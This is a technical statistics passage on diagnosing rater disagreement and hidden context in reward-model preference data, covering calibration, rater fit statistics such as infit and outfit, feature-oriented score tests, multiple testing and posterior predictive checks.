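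The cleanest comparison uses groups of raters who judged exactly the same pairs. A pooled model makes the same predictions for both groups, so its errors cancel when we subtract one group's average residual from the other's:

average residual in group 1 − average residual in group 2 = choice rate in group 1 − choice rate in group 2

The result doesn't depend on how good the model is. It also holds within any range of predictions, so we can detect gaps like those in the table of close and clear pairs.

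MultiPref allows such a comparison because two experts and two ordinary raters judged every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary raters agreed with each other. The experts and the ordinary raters picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs.

This figure is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of ordinary raters prefer the same response in every pair, so the groups don't differ at all. Ignoring ties, two agreeing experts would still oppose two agreeing ordinary raters by chance in

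2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² ≈ 11%

of such pairs. To show that expertise matters, we would have to compare the 9.2% with the rate after randomly reassigning the four judgements on each pair to the two groups.

Jha also found that both groups ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically, although switching from experts to ordinary raters changed individual win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Many disagreements about single pairs had cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that such shifts would almost certainly change the ranking of 20 models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. Many datasets do not allow this kind of study. In PRISM, for instance, each conversation has only one rater, so a comparison between raters has to use similar prompts instead of identical ones.

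### The cost of pooling

Log loss can measure how much worse a pooled model predicts because it ignores differences between raters. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use "belief" to mean the way of judging a question that leads a person to choose as they do. Let B be the rater's belief, and let G now be a recorded label such as the rater's country or political party.

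The best prediction that ignores beliefs is the pooled rate P(y | x). Its average log loss is the entropy H(Y | x), which measures how unpredictable the choice Y is given the input. A predictor that also knows the belief can reduce the average loss to H(Y | B, x). The difference is the cost of pooling:

H(Y | x) − H(Y | B, x) = I(Y; B | x)

This quantity is the mutual information between choice and belief. It is zero if people with different beliefs choose each response at the same rate. A model that also gets the pooled rate wrong has a further loss.

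In the length example, the two types of rater are the beliefs. The pooled prediction of 0.65 has an average log loss of

−0.65 ln 0.65 − 0.35 ln 0.35 ≈ 0.647 nats

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Predicting 0.8 for one type and 0.3 for the other gives losses of 0.500 and 0.611, or 0.534 on average when weighted by 70% and 30%. Pooling therefore costs 0.114 nats per choice (from the unrounded figures). In the example of close and clear pairs, the cost is only 0.016 nats.

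We rarely know people's beliefs, but we may have a label. How much of the cost can the label reveal? The chain rule for mutual information lets us add the information from belief and label in either order:

I(Y; B, G | x) = I(Y; G | x) + I(Y; B | G, x)

I(Y; B, G | x) = I(Y; B | x) + I(Y; G | B, x)

Li, Song and colleagues assume that the label tells us nothing more about the choice once we know the belief, so I(Y; G | B, x) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

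I(Y; B | x) = I(Y; G | x) + I(Y; B | G, x)

The term I(Y; G | x) is the part of the loss that comes from differences between labels, and I(Y; B | G, x) is the part that comes from differences among people with the same label. A subgroup check by label can reveal only the first part.

Suppose half the raters in the length example are experts. Of the experts, 90% belong to the type that usually prefers longer responses, while the other raters are split evenly between the two types. Experts then pick the longer response 75% of the time and the others 55% of the time, so the pooled prediction is 10 points too low for experts and 10 points too high for the rest. Adding the expert label to the model would reduce the loss by 0.022 nats, about a fifth of the total loss from ignoring rater type. The other 0.092 nats come from differences within the two groups. If experts and non-experts had the same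 mix of types, the model would be calibrated in both groups and the check would show no miscalibration, even though the raters still disagreed just as much.

Li, Song and colleagues estimated the information in recorded labels for several datasets. In OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, political party provided 0.035 bits (0.024 nats) on average, about as much as if two equally large groups chose an option 61% and 39% of the time. In DICES, where people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, the rater's race provided 0.057 bits. In ArtELingo, where people named the emotion a painting evoked, the language of the annotation provided 0.563 bits. None of these datasets contains choices between two responses. The researchers picked the most informative label for each dataset and dropped datasets whose labels were not clearly informative, so a typical label probably reveals less.

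Even when the label has a low value, there may be little left to find within each group. People with the same label may hold different beliefs, or they may all be undecided. Li, Song and colleagues give the example of a Van Gogh painting that makes half of its viewers report contentment and half report sadness. If each viewer has a firm reaction, knowing it removes all the uncertainty, and pooling the viewers raises the log loss by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If every viewer is torn equally between the two emotions, pooling doesn't raise the log loss. A model that predicts 50% has the same calibration and the same log loss in both cases. Li, Song and colleagues train a model to infer the beliefs behind such choices, but one choice per viewer on this question can't show which case is true.

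The assumption about labels can also fail. Two raters may judge a question the same way but work under different instructions, and a label identifying their employer would then help predict their choices even if we knew their beliefs. We could restore the assumption by counting the instructions as part of the belief, but the log loss we attribute to pooling depends on which influences we count this way. If we count every momentary influence, belief determines the choice completely, and we attribute the entire log loss of the pooled prediction to pooling.

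When the true group is unknown, a recorded proxy label can still be used to put an upper bound on the model's calibration error for that group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives such bounds. Correcting the model for the proxy groups can substantially lower them.

The rater's identity is often the most informative label available. A check by rater can reveal the full effect of pooling if each rater always judges by the same belief, but it will miss part of the effect if, for example, a rater values detail in the morning and brevity in the afternoon. The check also needs many choices from each rater. The average MultiPref rater made 184 choices, which is only about 37 per bin in a diagram with five equal bins. At a rate of 70%, the standard error in each bin is about 7.5 percentage points, as large as the gaps in the example of close and clear pairs.

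## Residuals and fit statistics for each rater

Summing the residuals from all of a rater's choices gives one number per rater and needs less data than a calibration curve. But that number can hide a preference, depending on how we sum the residuals.

### Three residuals for one choice

Statisticians call the residual used so far, y − p, the raw residual. The Pearson residual divides it by the standard deviation of the choice:

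(y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

If p is the correct probability, the squared Pearson residual averages exactly 1, whatever the value of p. The deviance residual is the square root of twice the log loss, with the same sign as y − p. The table lists the response with the higher predicted reward first.

| Prediction | Rater's choice | Raw | Pearson | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | First response | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
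| 50% | Second response | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.18 |
| 80% | Favourite | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 80% | Other response | −0.80 | −2.00 | −1.79 |
| 98% | Favourite | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 98% | Other response | −0.98 | −7.00 | −2.80 |

When a rater rejects a response that the model gave a 98% chance of winning, the Pearson residual is −7 but the deviance residual is only −2.8, so Pearson residuals give rare surprises much more weight. But even when the model is right, squared deviance residuals average 1.39 at a prediction of 50% and 0.20 at 98%, so a rater's total is hard to interpret until we calculate the total expected for that rater's pairs.

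### From choices to raters

For a rater with n choices, the total raw residual is Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ). If the model describes the rater and the choices are independent, the total averages zero. Dividing it by its standard error gives a z score:

z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose a rater judges 50 pairs, and the model gives its favourite an 80% chance in each. We expect the rater to pick the favourite 40 times, with a standard error of √(50 × 0.16) = 2.83. The rater picks it 30 times, so z = −10/2.83 = −3.54.

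Two other statistics come from educational testing. He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016), in *TopicResponse*, give the usual definitions for the Rasch model, which predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, so the definitions carry over:

Outfit = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

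Infit = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Outfit is the plain average of the squared Pearson residuals. Infit weights each one by p(1 − p), so close pairs count for more. Both have an expected value of 1. A value above 1 means the rater's choices are less predictable than the model implies, and a value below 1 means they are more predictable.

In the example, 30 choices contribute 0.25 each to outfit and 20 contribute 4 each, so outfit is (7.5 + 80)/50 = 1.75. Infit is also 1.75. When every prediction is the same, both depend only on how often the rater picked the favourite, so they give no information beyond the z score.

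Outfit and infit can differ widely when the predicted probabilities vary from pair to pair. Suppose another rater picks the favourite in 39 of 49 pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance, which is almost exactly as predicted, and then rejects a 98% favourite. That one choice adds 49 to the sum of squared standardized residuals and brings outfit to 1.98, but infit is only 1.13. A high outfit with a normal infit is a reason to look for a few odd choices, perhaps misclicks, before concluding that the rater has unusual tastes.

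Neither statistic can detect anything on pairs where the model predicts 50%, because the squared Pearson residual is 1 whichever response the rater picks. The variance of the squared residual is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4, which is zero at 50% and 2.25 at 80%. For 50 pairs at 80%, the standard error of outfit is √(2.25/50), or 0.21.

Analysts usually accept values from 0.7 to 1.3, or from 0.8 to 1.2, according to He and colleagues. If the model gives one response in each pair an 80% chance of being chosen, about 11% of raters who judge 50 pairs would fall outside the wider range by chance, even if their choices follow the model's probabilities exactly. With 184 pairs, the MultiPref average, fewer than 1% would. A fixed range is therefore too strict for raters with few choices and too lenient for those with thousands.

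### Residuals oriented by a feature

Squaring a residual removes its direction, which may be what we want to know. Suppose the model gives the longer response an 80% chance of being preferred in half the pairs, and gives the shorter response the same chance in the other half. The table compares three raters.

| Rater | Picks favourite when it is longer | Picks favourite when it is shorter | Expected outfit | Average residual, favourite first | Average residual, longer first |
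|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 2.125 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Picks the longer response 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 2.125 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Has a milder taste for length | 100% | 60% | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |

Outfit, infit and the rate of picking the favourite do not distinguish the first two raters, even though one has no preference and the other strongly prefers longer responses. Averaging the residuals with the longer response listed first in every pair does distinguish them. For the rater who prefers longer responses, an average residual of +0.3 over 50 pairs gives a z score of 5.3.

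The third rater is more worrying because fit statistics can miss the problem. This rater picks the favourite 80% of the time overall, exactly as predicted, and has an expected outfit of 1. The rater's preference for longer responses shows up only in the length-oriented residual, which has a z score of 3.5 over 50 pairs.

The same method works for features that vary in degree. Let xᵢ be the first response's value minus the second's, such as the difference in length or in the number of bullet points. The statistic is then

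z = Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ xᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

To see why, we can add a term γxᵢ to the score difference in pair i, where γ measures this rater's extra preference for the feature. At γ = 0, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to γ is Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ). A sum far from zero means a nonzero γ would predict the rater's choices better. This is a score test, and it doesn't require fitting a new model for each rater.

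The test covers only the features we think to try, and those features can be correlated. Structured answers tend to be longer, so a rater who likes headings may appear to like length. Regressing the residuals on several features at once can separate the two preferences if the data contain enough long unstructured answers and short structured ones.

### Misfit among raters in education

Rater misfit has a practical history in comparative judgement, a method of assessing students' work in which teachers or examiners see two scripts at a time and choose the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a score for each script. No More Marking, a company that runs such assessments, has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017 and assessed over 3 million pieces of writing. It used only human raters until 2025, when it added AI judges as an option.

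The company's guide to the statistic, No More Marking's *Judge Infit*, gives typical values based on its own data.

| Setting | Decisions by the rater | Average infit | Infit that suggests inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school: short texts, many raters | 0 to 20 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| Primary school: short texts, many raters | 21 or more | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Secondary school: longer texts, fewer raters | 0 to 20 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
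| Secondary school: longer texts, fewer raters | 21 or more | 0.91 | 1.29 |

For a rater with 30 decisions, an infit of 1.5 is within the threshold for primary schools but over the one for secondary schools. The company labels the last column "95% infit". If that means the 95th percentile, about one rater in 20 exceeds the threshold in data like these, however carefully everyone judges. The guide advises against relying on infit before a rater has made 20 decisions, or when AI judges have made most of the decisions. In its national assessments, the company excludes a rater from moderation if their infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the other raters on the task.

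According to the guide, a rater with high infit may be careless or may hold a different but legitimate view of good writing. The guide suggests checking whether the rater judged too quickly. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, also name carelessness and a personal reading of the criterion as possible causes. They suggest checking the rater's median time per decision and how often the rater picked the script on the left. They also suggest removing the rater, refitting the model and correlating the new scores with the old.

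A high correlation shows that the rater barely affected the scores, which may be all an exam board needs to know, but it doesn't show who was right. Jones and Davies recommend using several raters partly because experts value different things in an essay, such as covering the content or developing an argument. But excluding raters for misfit removes some of that variety.

A rater's misfit also depends on how many other raters share their taste. In the earlier length example, one type of rater picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time. In every row below, the second type's choices stay the same and only the mix of raters changes.

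| Share of raters who usually pick the shorter response | Pooled prediction for the longer response | Their expected outfit | Expected outfit of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 2.20 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 65% | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Raters in a small minority look erratic, while raters in a group that makes up half the population look almost normal. Dropping raters with high outfit therefore tends to remove minority views first, and refitting the model then makes the remaining minority raters look even more erratic.

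Raters' own reasons can help to explain why a rater misfits. Whitehouse (2013), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, analysed a trial by the English exam board AQA in which 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons of 564 essays. After each decision, the raters typed a short note about what had been uppermost in their minds. They had no mark scheme in front of them, but their notes mostly used the language of the mark scheme and the exam's assessment objectives. The raters evidently shared criteria from their training and teaching, so it would be reasonable to ask a misfitting rater in that group for an explanation. People who compare chatbot answers often share no such training, so a difference of opinion is a more plausible cause of misfit among them.

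One of Whitehouse's raters noted tossing a coin when a decision was too hard, as the instructions had suggested. Tossing a coin on easy pairs raises outfit, but on a 50% pair it does not, because either result contributes exactly 1.

McGrane's *Rasch analysis of comparative judgements* tests these statistics on simulated choices. Of 48 simulated raters, each making 49 choices among eight objects, two answered at random. The software flagged two raters. One was a random rater, with an infit of 2.23 and an outfit of 2.87. The other had an infit of 0.65, which indicates unusually predictable choices. Random answers on these pairs should give an infit of about 1.7, so the software almost certainly flagged an ordinary rater and missed the other random one.

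McGrane's software also breaks a rater's residuals down by object. The flagged random rater overrated the weakest object and underrated the three strongest. We would expect this pattern from random choices, which pull every object towards a 50% win rate. A rater with a particular taste would overrate objects that had something other than weakness in common.

Dropping misfitting raters may make little difference to a study's conclusions. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the scores that eight people gave 1,600 news summaries, and another to scores from 17 language models. The summaries with large residuals differed between people and language models. This difference remained after the researchers removed the raters flagged by infit or outfit, so a few erratic raters had not produced it. Cong and colleagues caution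 that a large residual can come from disagreement, from a poorly fitting Rasch model or from structure the model leaves out.

### Diagnostics for objects as well as raters

Residuals can also be grouped by the objects people compare. *A diagnostic framework for the Bradley–Terry model* (Wu, Niezink and Junker, 2022) develops diagnostics for both the objects and the people who compare them, and applies these diagnostics to two survey datasets as illustrations.

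Objects and raters need different fit statistics. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits a free score for each object, which makes the model match the object's overall win rate. The object's residuals therefore sum to zero on the training data, even if it beats strong opponents and loses to weak ones. Detecting this pattern requires squared residuals or separate sums for different kinds of opponent. The pooled model has no free parameter for each rater, so a rater's residuals can sum to a value far from zero.

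Some objects and raters have too few comparisons for either check. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) describes a survey in which 52 members of a university department made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities, or about 14 per person. One activity, "Virtual Meeting", appeared in only eight comparisons. When its score was fixed at zero as the reference, the other 20 scores all had wide confidence intervals. The paper recommends making the scores sum to zero instead. The choice doesn't affect residuals, which depend only on score differences.

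The R package BradleyTerry2 provides a Pearson residual for each comparison and a combined residual for each object. Its manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), demonstrates the combined residuals on fights between male lizards, using a deliberately simple model that predicts the winner from body length. The residuals rise clearly with a measure of the ultraviolet colour of the lizards' throats, which the model omits. They would show no trend against a variable already in the model, because fitting removes it. The package also gives each residual a weight, since a large residual based on few fights may be due to chance.

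A response in reward-model data usually appears in only one comparison, so per-response residuals would be nearly useless. Grouping responses by a feature, as in the length-oriented test, is the closest equivalent of the lizard plot.

BradleyTerry2 models can also include recorded facts about raters. In one of the package's examples, 303 students compare six European management schools, and the model lets a student's command of Spanish affect their preference for Barcelona. But the package can't yet fit random effects for raters, which would capture differences that the recorded facts don't explain.

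### What changes for a neural reward model

In comparative judgement, the residuals usually come from the same choices used to fit the scores. This is tolerable because there are far more choices than scores. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per script, or about one fitted score for every ten choices. At that ratio, fitting shrinks the squared residuals by roughly 10%. This may help explain why the average infit in secondary schools is about 0.9, although the primary school averages are above 1.

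A neural reward model can have more parameters than there are choices, and almost every response is new to it. If the model memorises the training data and gives each chosen response a probability of 95%, every rater has an outfit of 0.05, including those who clicked at random. The residuals therefore have to be computed on pairs held out from training.

Holding out a tenth of the data would leave the average MultiPref rater with only 18 usable choices. Cross-fitting avoids this loss. We divide the prompts into, say, five parts and train five models, each on four parts, then use each model to predict the choices in the part left out of its training. This gives every choice a held-out prediction but requires five training runs. We must divide the data by prompt, because near-copies of a response in the training data could leak information about the rater's choice.

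Even when the data are split by prompt, a prolific rater influences the predictions through their choices on other prompts. If one person supplied a third of the training data, the model has partly learned that person's taste, and their residuals will look small. Splitting the data by rater as well removes this effect, because each model is then tested only on raters absent from its training data. This test is stricter but leaves less training data for each model.

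Poor pooled calibration can also distort the fit statistics of typical raters. Suppose the model gives its favourite an 80% chance on new pairs where each rater picks that favourite 75% of the time. A typical rater then has an expected outfit of 1.19. After 1,000 choices, their expected z score is −4.0, so almost every prolific rater would look like a misfit. Temperature scaling fitted on separate held-out choices fixes this if the error is simple overconfidence. For a feature-oriented residual, subtracting the other raters' average on similar pairs helps, because the model may underrate long answers for everyone.

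Held-out data can also test the Bradley–Terry formula itself. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares the model's log loss on held-out comparisons with that of a baseline that uses the observed win rate for each pair of objects. If the baseline predicts better, a single score per object probably can't describe the choices. The method combines this test with three checks on the training data, including the largest standardised residual, and treats two or more warnings as a sign of likely misspecification. It suits a leaderboard, where the same pairs recur, but doesn't work for most reward-model data, where each pair has only one choice and so no win rate to use as a baseline. According to the paper, the checks also do not address systematic bias in a judge.

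### Many raters and few choices

Testing every rater produces false alarms. If 1,394 raters all choose exactly as the model predicts, a test at the 1% level will flag about 14 of them. Testing each rater for five features as well as for overall fit would take 8,364 tests and produce about 84 false alarms.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag among 1,394 raters below 5%, we would flag only z scores beyond about ±4.1. The rater with a z score of −3.54 would no longer be flagged. Holm's method, which McGrane's software uses, is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,394, the next with 0.05/1,393 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

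These corrections suit decisions about individuals, such as whether to exclude someone. For choosing which raters to review, it is usually better to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. At a rate of 5%, we would expect about five false flags among 100 flagged raters.

The normal approximation behind the z score is also least accurate in the tails, where these corrections apply. Under the approximation, the chance that a rater picks the favourite in 30 or fewer of 50 pairs is 0.02%, but the exact binomial probability is 0.09%. Among 1,394 ordinary raters with such pairs, we should expect one or two to score this low by chance. When the predictions vary from pair to pair, simulating choices from the model gives a more reliable reference distribution.

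Stricter thresholds require more choices per rater. For an 80% chance of flagging a rater who picks an 80% favourite only 60% of the time, a single test at the 1% level needs about 50 choices, while the Bonferroni threshold for 1,394 raters needs about 107. An unflagged rater with ten choices may be just as unusual as a flagged rater with 200. A list of flagged raters therefore over-represents prolific raters, and comparing the number of flags in two groups is misleading unless the comparison accounts for how much each group judged.

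We can find out whether raters differ even when we can't pick out individual raters. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge five pairs. Half have the milder taste for length from the earlier table, and half have the mirror-image taste for brevity. The model's 80% predictions are right on average, and hardly any rater stands out. But the squared length-oriented z score averages 2 across raters, compared with an expected 1 if everyone followed the model. The standard error of that average is about 0.045 under the model, so an average of 2 is very strong evidence that raters differ.

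The plain average of the residuals would be zero here, because the two tastes cancel. If we average residuals over a group, such as experts, we should count each rater as one unit when we compute the standard error, because we can learn a lot about one expert from a hundred of their choices but little about experts in general. McGrane's software does this when it compares groups, and it gives no test result if a group has fewer than eight raters.

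## Posterior predictive checks

If a reward model is right, a rater's squared z score averages 1. The expected value of most other statistics is harder to work out, such as the gap between the two most extreme raters when some raters made ten choices and others made thousands. In a posterior predictive check, we handle such statistics by simulation. We use the fitted model to generate artificial choices for the real pairs and raters, then see whether the real choices look like the artificial ones.

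Posterior predictive checks come from Bayesian statistics, which uses probability distributions to describe uncertainty about a model's parameters. The prior distribution describes this uncertainty before we see the data, and the posterior distribution describes it afterwards. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) formally defined the check, and *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended it to a wider range of statistics.

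### The procedure

For preference data, the check has four steps:

1. Draw one set of parameters, θ, from the posterior.
2. Calculate the predicted preference probability of every real pair under θ, and simulate a choice with that probability. The prompts, the responses and the rater assigned to each pair stay the same.
3. Calculate a discrepancy D, which is any number that measures misfit, for the real choices and for the simulated ones.
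4. Repeat many times, and report how often the simulated D is at least as large as the real one.

That share estimates the posterior predictive p-value. With y for the real choices and y′ for the simulated ones, it is

p-value = P(D(y′, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y)

If the simulated discrepancy reaches the real one in 20 of 1,000 rounds, the p-value is 0.02, so the model rarely produces this much misfit by chance.

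Rubin's version used statistics calculated from the data alone, such as how much raters differ in their rate of picking the longer response. Gelman and colleagues let the discrepancy D depend on θ as well, as a residual does. Using the drawn parameters saves a great deal of computing because we don't have to refit the model to every simulated dataset. A traditional goodness-of-fit statistic would require that refitting, because it compares the data with the best-fitting version of the model.

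They also recommend plotting the real data beside several simulated datasets. One example is a model of death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, which assumes that the rate rises ever faster with age. The p-value was a borderline 6.3%, but the plot showed that most simulated rates were higher than the real ones at the oldest ages, probably because the insurer had screened out some high-risk older people. A similar plot of raters' mean residuals would show whether an unusually wide spread comes from a few unusual raters or from all of them.

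The simulated datasets provide a reference distribution for any statistic we can calculate. This is useful for the spread between raters, which has no fixed reference like the diagonal for a calibration curve. The simulated datasets also reproduce the design of the real data, including raters with few choices.

### Three discrepancies for preference data

Three discrepancies suit the question of whether groups or raters differ:

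- the sum of squared group z scores, where a group can be a rater, a prompt category or a month
- the variance of the raters' mean residuals
- the largest absolute z score of any rater

Suppose each rater judges 50 pairs, and the model gives its favourite an 80% chance in every pair. If the model is right, a rater's mean residual has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

Suppose the real mean residuals have a standard deviation of 0.12. Variances of independent sources add up, so the spread that chance doesn't explain is

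√(0.12² − 0.057²) ≈ 0.106

If the raters' underlying rates are roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of raters would pick the favourite between 69% and 91% of the time. With 100 raters, about 95% of simulated datasets would have a standard deviation between 0.049 and 0.065, so 0.12 is far outside the range the model can produce.

The discrepancies are sensitive to different problems. The table gives the approximate chance that each discrepancy has a p-value below 5% when 100 raters judge 50 such pairs each.

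| How raters choose | Sum of squared rater z scores | Variance of mean residuals | Largest absolute z score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picks at random, and 99 follow the model | 57% | 56% | 90% |
| Half pick the favourite 85% of the time, half 75% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| All pick the favourite 75% of the time | over 99% | 32% | 47% |

The largest z score is best at finding a single odd rater, while the sum of squares and the variance are better at finding many small differences. In the last row, the raters are all alike but the model is overconfident. The sum of squares nearly always detects this overconfidence, which is easy to mistake for a difference between raters. The variance is less affected because it measures each rater's distance from the average rater, so it is the better choice for measuring disagreement, especially after temperature scaling has removed any general overconfidence.

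Using the largest z score also accounts for the number of raters tested. The rater in the earlier example who picked an 80% favourite in only 30 of 50 pairs had a z score of −3.54. If all raters follow the model, at least one would have a z score that extreme in about 9% of simulated datasets with 100 raters, and in 73% with 1,394 raters.

Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for checking several discrepancies, because they assume every model is wrong somewhere and want to describe where it fits badly. This is reasonable for exploring data, but anyone who tries 30 discrepancies and reports the smallest p-value as evidence that raters differ needs to adjust for the number tried.

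They advise choosing discrepancies that match the model's intended use. Some models they examined estimated a population's median very well but its total badly, and a check based on the sample total revealed the problem. If a developer worries that a reward model favours long answers, the matching discrepancy is the variance across raters of their mean residuals, computed with the longer response listed first. Listing the response the model scores higher first can hide raters' opposite preferences about length, as we saw with the residuals.

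No discrepancy based on raters' means can find differences between raters who made only one choice each. Let τ be the standard deviation of the raters' true rates of picking the favourite, q their average rate and n the number of choices per rater. The variance of the observed rates is then

τ² + (q(1 − q) − τ²) / n

When n = 1, τ cancels and the variance is q(1 − q), however much the raters differ. LMArena's short voting sessions are therefore no more useful for this check than for a calibration curve.

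### Precedents in ranking statistics

Statisticians have used these checks for decades to test whether one model can describe a varied group of people. Gelman and colleagues analysed 93 infants, scored on movement and crying at four months and on fear at 14 months. A model with a single type of infant, analogous to a pooled reward model, had p-values of 2.4% and 5.8% on two versions of the same discrepancy. A model with two types, inhibited and uninhibited, had 93% and 74%. The higher p-values show that two types are enough to reproduce this feature of the data, but not that there are exactly two.

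Most of the closest precedents for checking models of preference data concern rankings. Yao and Böckenholt (1999), in *Bayesian estimation of Thurstonian ranking models based on the Gibbs sampler*, proposed predictive checks for models in which an item's appeal varies between judgements, following a normal distribution. According to a review in Mollica and Tardella (2020), *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models*, these checks compared how people ordered items in pairs, triples and groups of four. Yao and Böckenholt tested their methods in two simulation studies and on two sets of real rankings. They mainly found that the Gibbs sampler, which draws each unknown in turn given the others, is a promising way to avoid the numerical problems that had plagued these models.

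Tsai and Yao (2000), in *Testing Thurstonian Case V ranking models using posterior predictive checks*, tested whether such checks detect known faults. Case V is the simplest Thurstonian model, in which every item's appeal varies equally and independently. They simulated rankings that broke its assumptions, either because some items' appeal varied more than others' or because the rankers came from different populations. They also varied the number of items and rankers. They concluded that the checks can detect both local and overall misfit, even with sparse data. The review highlights one statistic they found useful, the number of times each item takes each rank.

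The case with different populations is a simple form of hidden context. The result probably carries over to Bradley–Terry models, since Mattos and Ramos (2021) note in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* that the two kinds of model give nearly identical estimates in practice.

*Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data* (Mollica and Tardella, 2015) gives the most detailed example. Their model divides people into types, each with its own set of Plackett–Luce scores. They used two discrepancies, one based on how often each item came first and one based on how often each item beat each other item. In a test on 100 simulated datasets containing four types of ranker, the p-values rose as they fitted more types, then levelled off near 0.5 once the model had at least four.

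They then analysed how 435 customers ranked six features of a car. A model with a single type of customer gave a p-value below 0.0001 for first choices. With two types, the p-values were 0.079 for first choices and 0.505 for pairs. About 71% of customers belonged to a type that cared most about the car's looks, and the other 29% to a type that cared most about price. The check therefore gave evidence of variety that was missed by the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to choose the number of types, which had favoured a single type.

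Their other dataset shows how a pooled check can mislead. In 1980, 15,449 members of the American Psychological Association ranked up to five candidates in an election, and a third of them named only one. A model with ten types of voter passed both checks, with p-values of 0.471 and 0.582. When Mollica and Tardella repeated the checks with the votes grouped by how many candidates each voter had ranked, both p-values fell below 0.0001.

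Separate models fitted to voters who had ranked one, two, three or four candidates (ranking four settles the fifth place) passed the posterior predictive checks. Types whose favourite was candidate C, the eventual winner, made up 56% of voters in these models, compared with 30% in the overall model. The overall model also contained two types, together 16% of voters, who favoured candidate B, although B had the fewest first places in every group. No type in the separate models favoured B.

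The overall model did not use the recorded length of a vote, much as a pooled reward model does not use the rater's identity. If a model of preference data passes a check, the check is therefore worth repeating with the discrepancy calculated separately for each recorded group and then summed.

### Using the data twice

Critics object that the check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which Johnson (2007), in *Comment*, calls "double use". Fitting the model to the real choices makes the simulated choices resemble them more than they should. The p-values then tend to be conservative, meaning that a wrong model passes too often.

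An example from Bayarri and Berger, which Rousseau (2021) presents in a set of slides, shows how severe this can be. The model assumes that n measurements come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation. We test it using the size of the sample mean, x̄. Simulating from the fitted model gives

p-value = 2[1 − Φ(√n |x̄| / σ̂)], with σ̂² = s² + x̄²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s² is the variance around the sample mean and σ̂ is the fitted standard deviation. If the true mean is far from zero, the model explains the large measurements with a large standard deviation. The ratio |x̄|/σ̂ therefore never exceeds 1. With four measurements, the p-value can't fall below 4.6%, even if all four are close to 1,000. The posterior predictive p-value is worse, with a minimum of 11.6%, because it replaces the normal distribution with a wider t distribution.

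Misfit can look milder in a posterior predictive check than in a classical test, especially when the model has many parameters. Gelman and colleagues describe a hypothetical linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations, whose misfit is three standard deviations above the expected value in a classical test but only one above in the posterior predictive check. They defend the milder result, arguing that the excess is small compared with the variation among 250 observations and may not harm practical conclusions.

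Gelman (2010) rejects the phrase "double use", arguing that the calculation conditions on the data exactly once, as all Bayesian inference does. In an exchange with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, Gelman (2014) adds that the p-value needs no calibration because it is the probability that new data would be more extreme than the real data, but Greenland was not persuaded. Gelman does accept that when the model is right, these p-values tend to cluster around 0.5, whereas classical p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

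Both sides can be right because they use the p-value for different purposes. Gelman's reading of a p-value of 0.3 is correct as a description of simulated data, but the same value is hard to interpret as a test of whether raters differ, since 0.3 may be unusually low for a correct model. A very low p-value is still good evidence of misfit, but a middling one is weak evidence that the model fits.

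When the spread between raters is checked on the training data, the amount of distortion depends on the model. A Bradley–Terry model with 20 scores fitted to 5,000 choices has no rater parameters, so it can absorb little of the difference between raters. A neural network that memorises its training data can absorb all of it. The real choices then always match the response the model scores higher, while some simulated choices do not, so the p-value for the spread will be close to 1 even if the raters have opposite tastes.

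The simplest remedy is a split check, which fits the model on one part of the data and compares real and simulated choices on the rest. The cross-fitting described for residuals lets us test every choice, but each fold has its own model, so we have to simulate each choice from the model that was not trained on its prompt.

Another remedy is to calibrate the p-value. We simulate many datasets from the fitted model, then refit the model and repeat the check on each one. If the real data have a p-value of 0.2 but only 3% of the simulated datasets have one that low, the calibrated p-value is 0.03. This is practical for a small Bradley–Terry model, but with a reward model, 200 simulated datasets would mean 200 more training runs.

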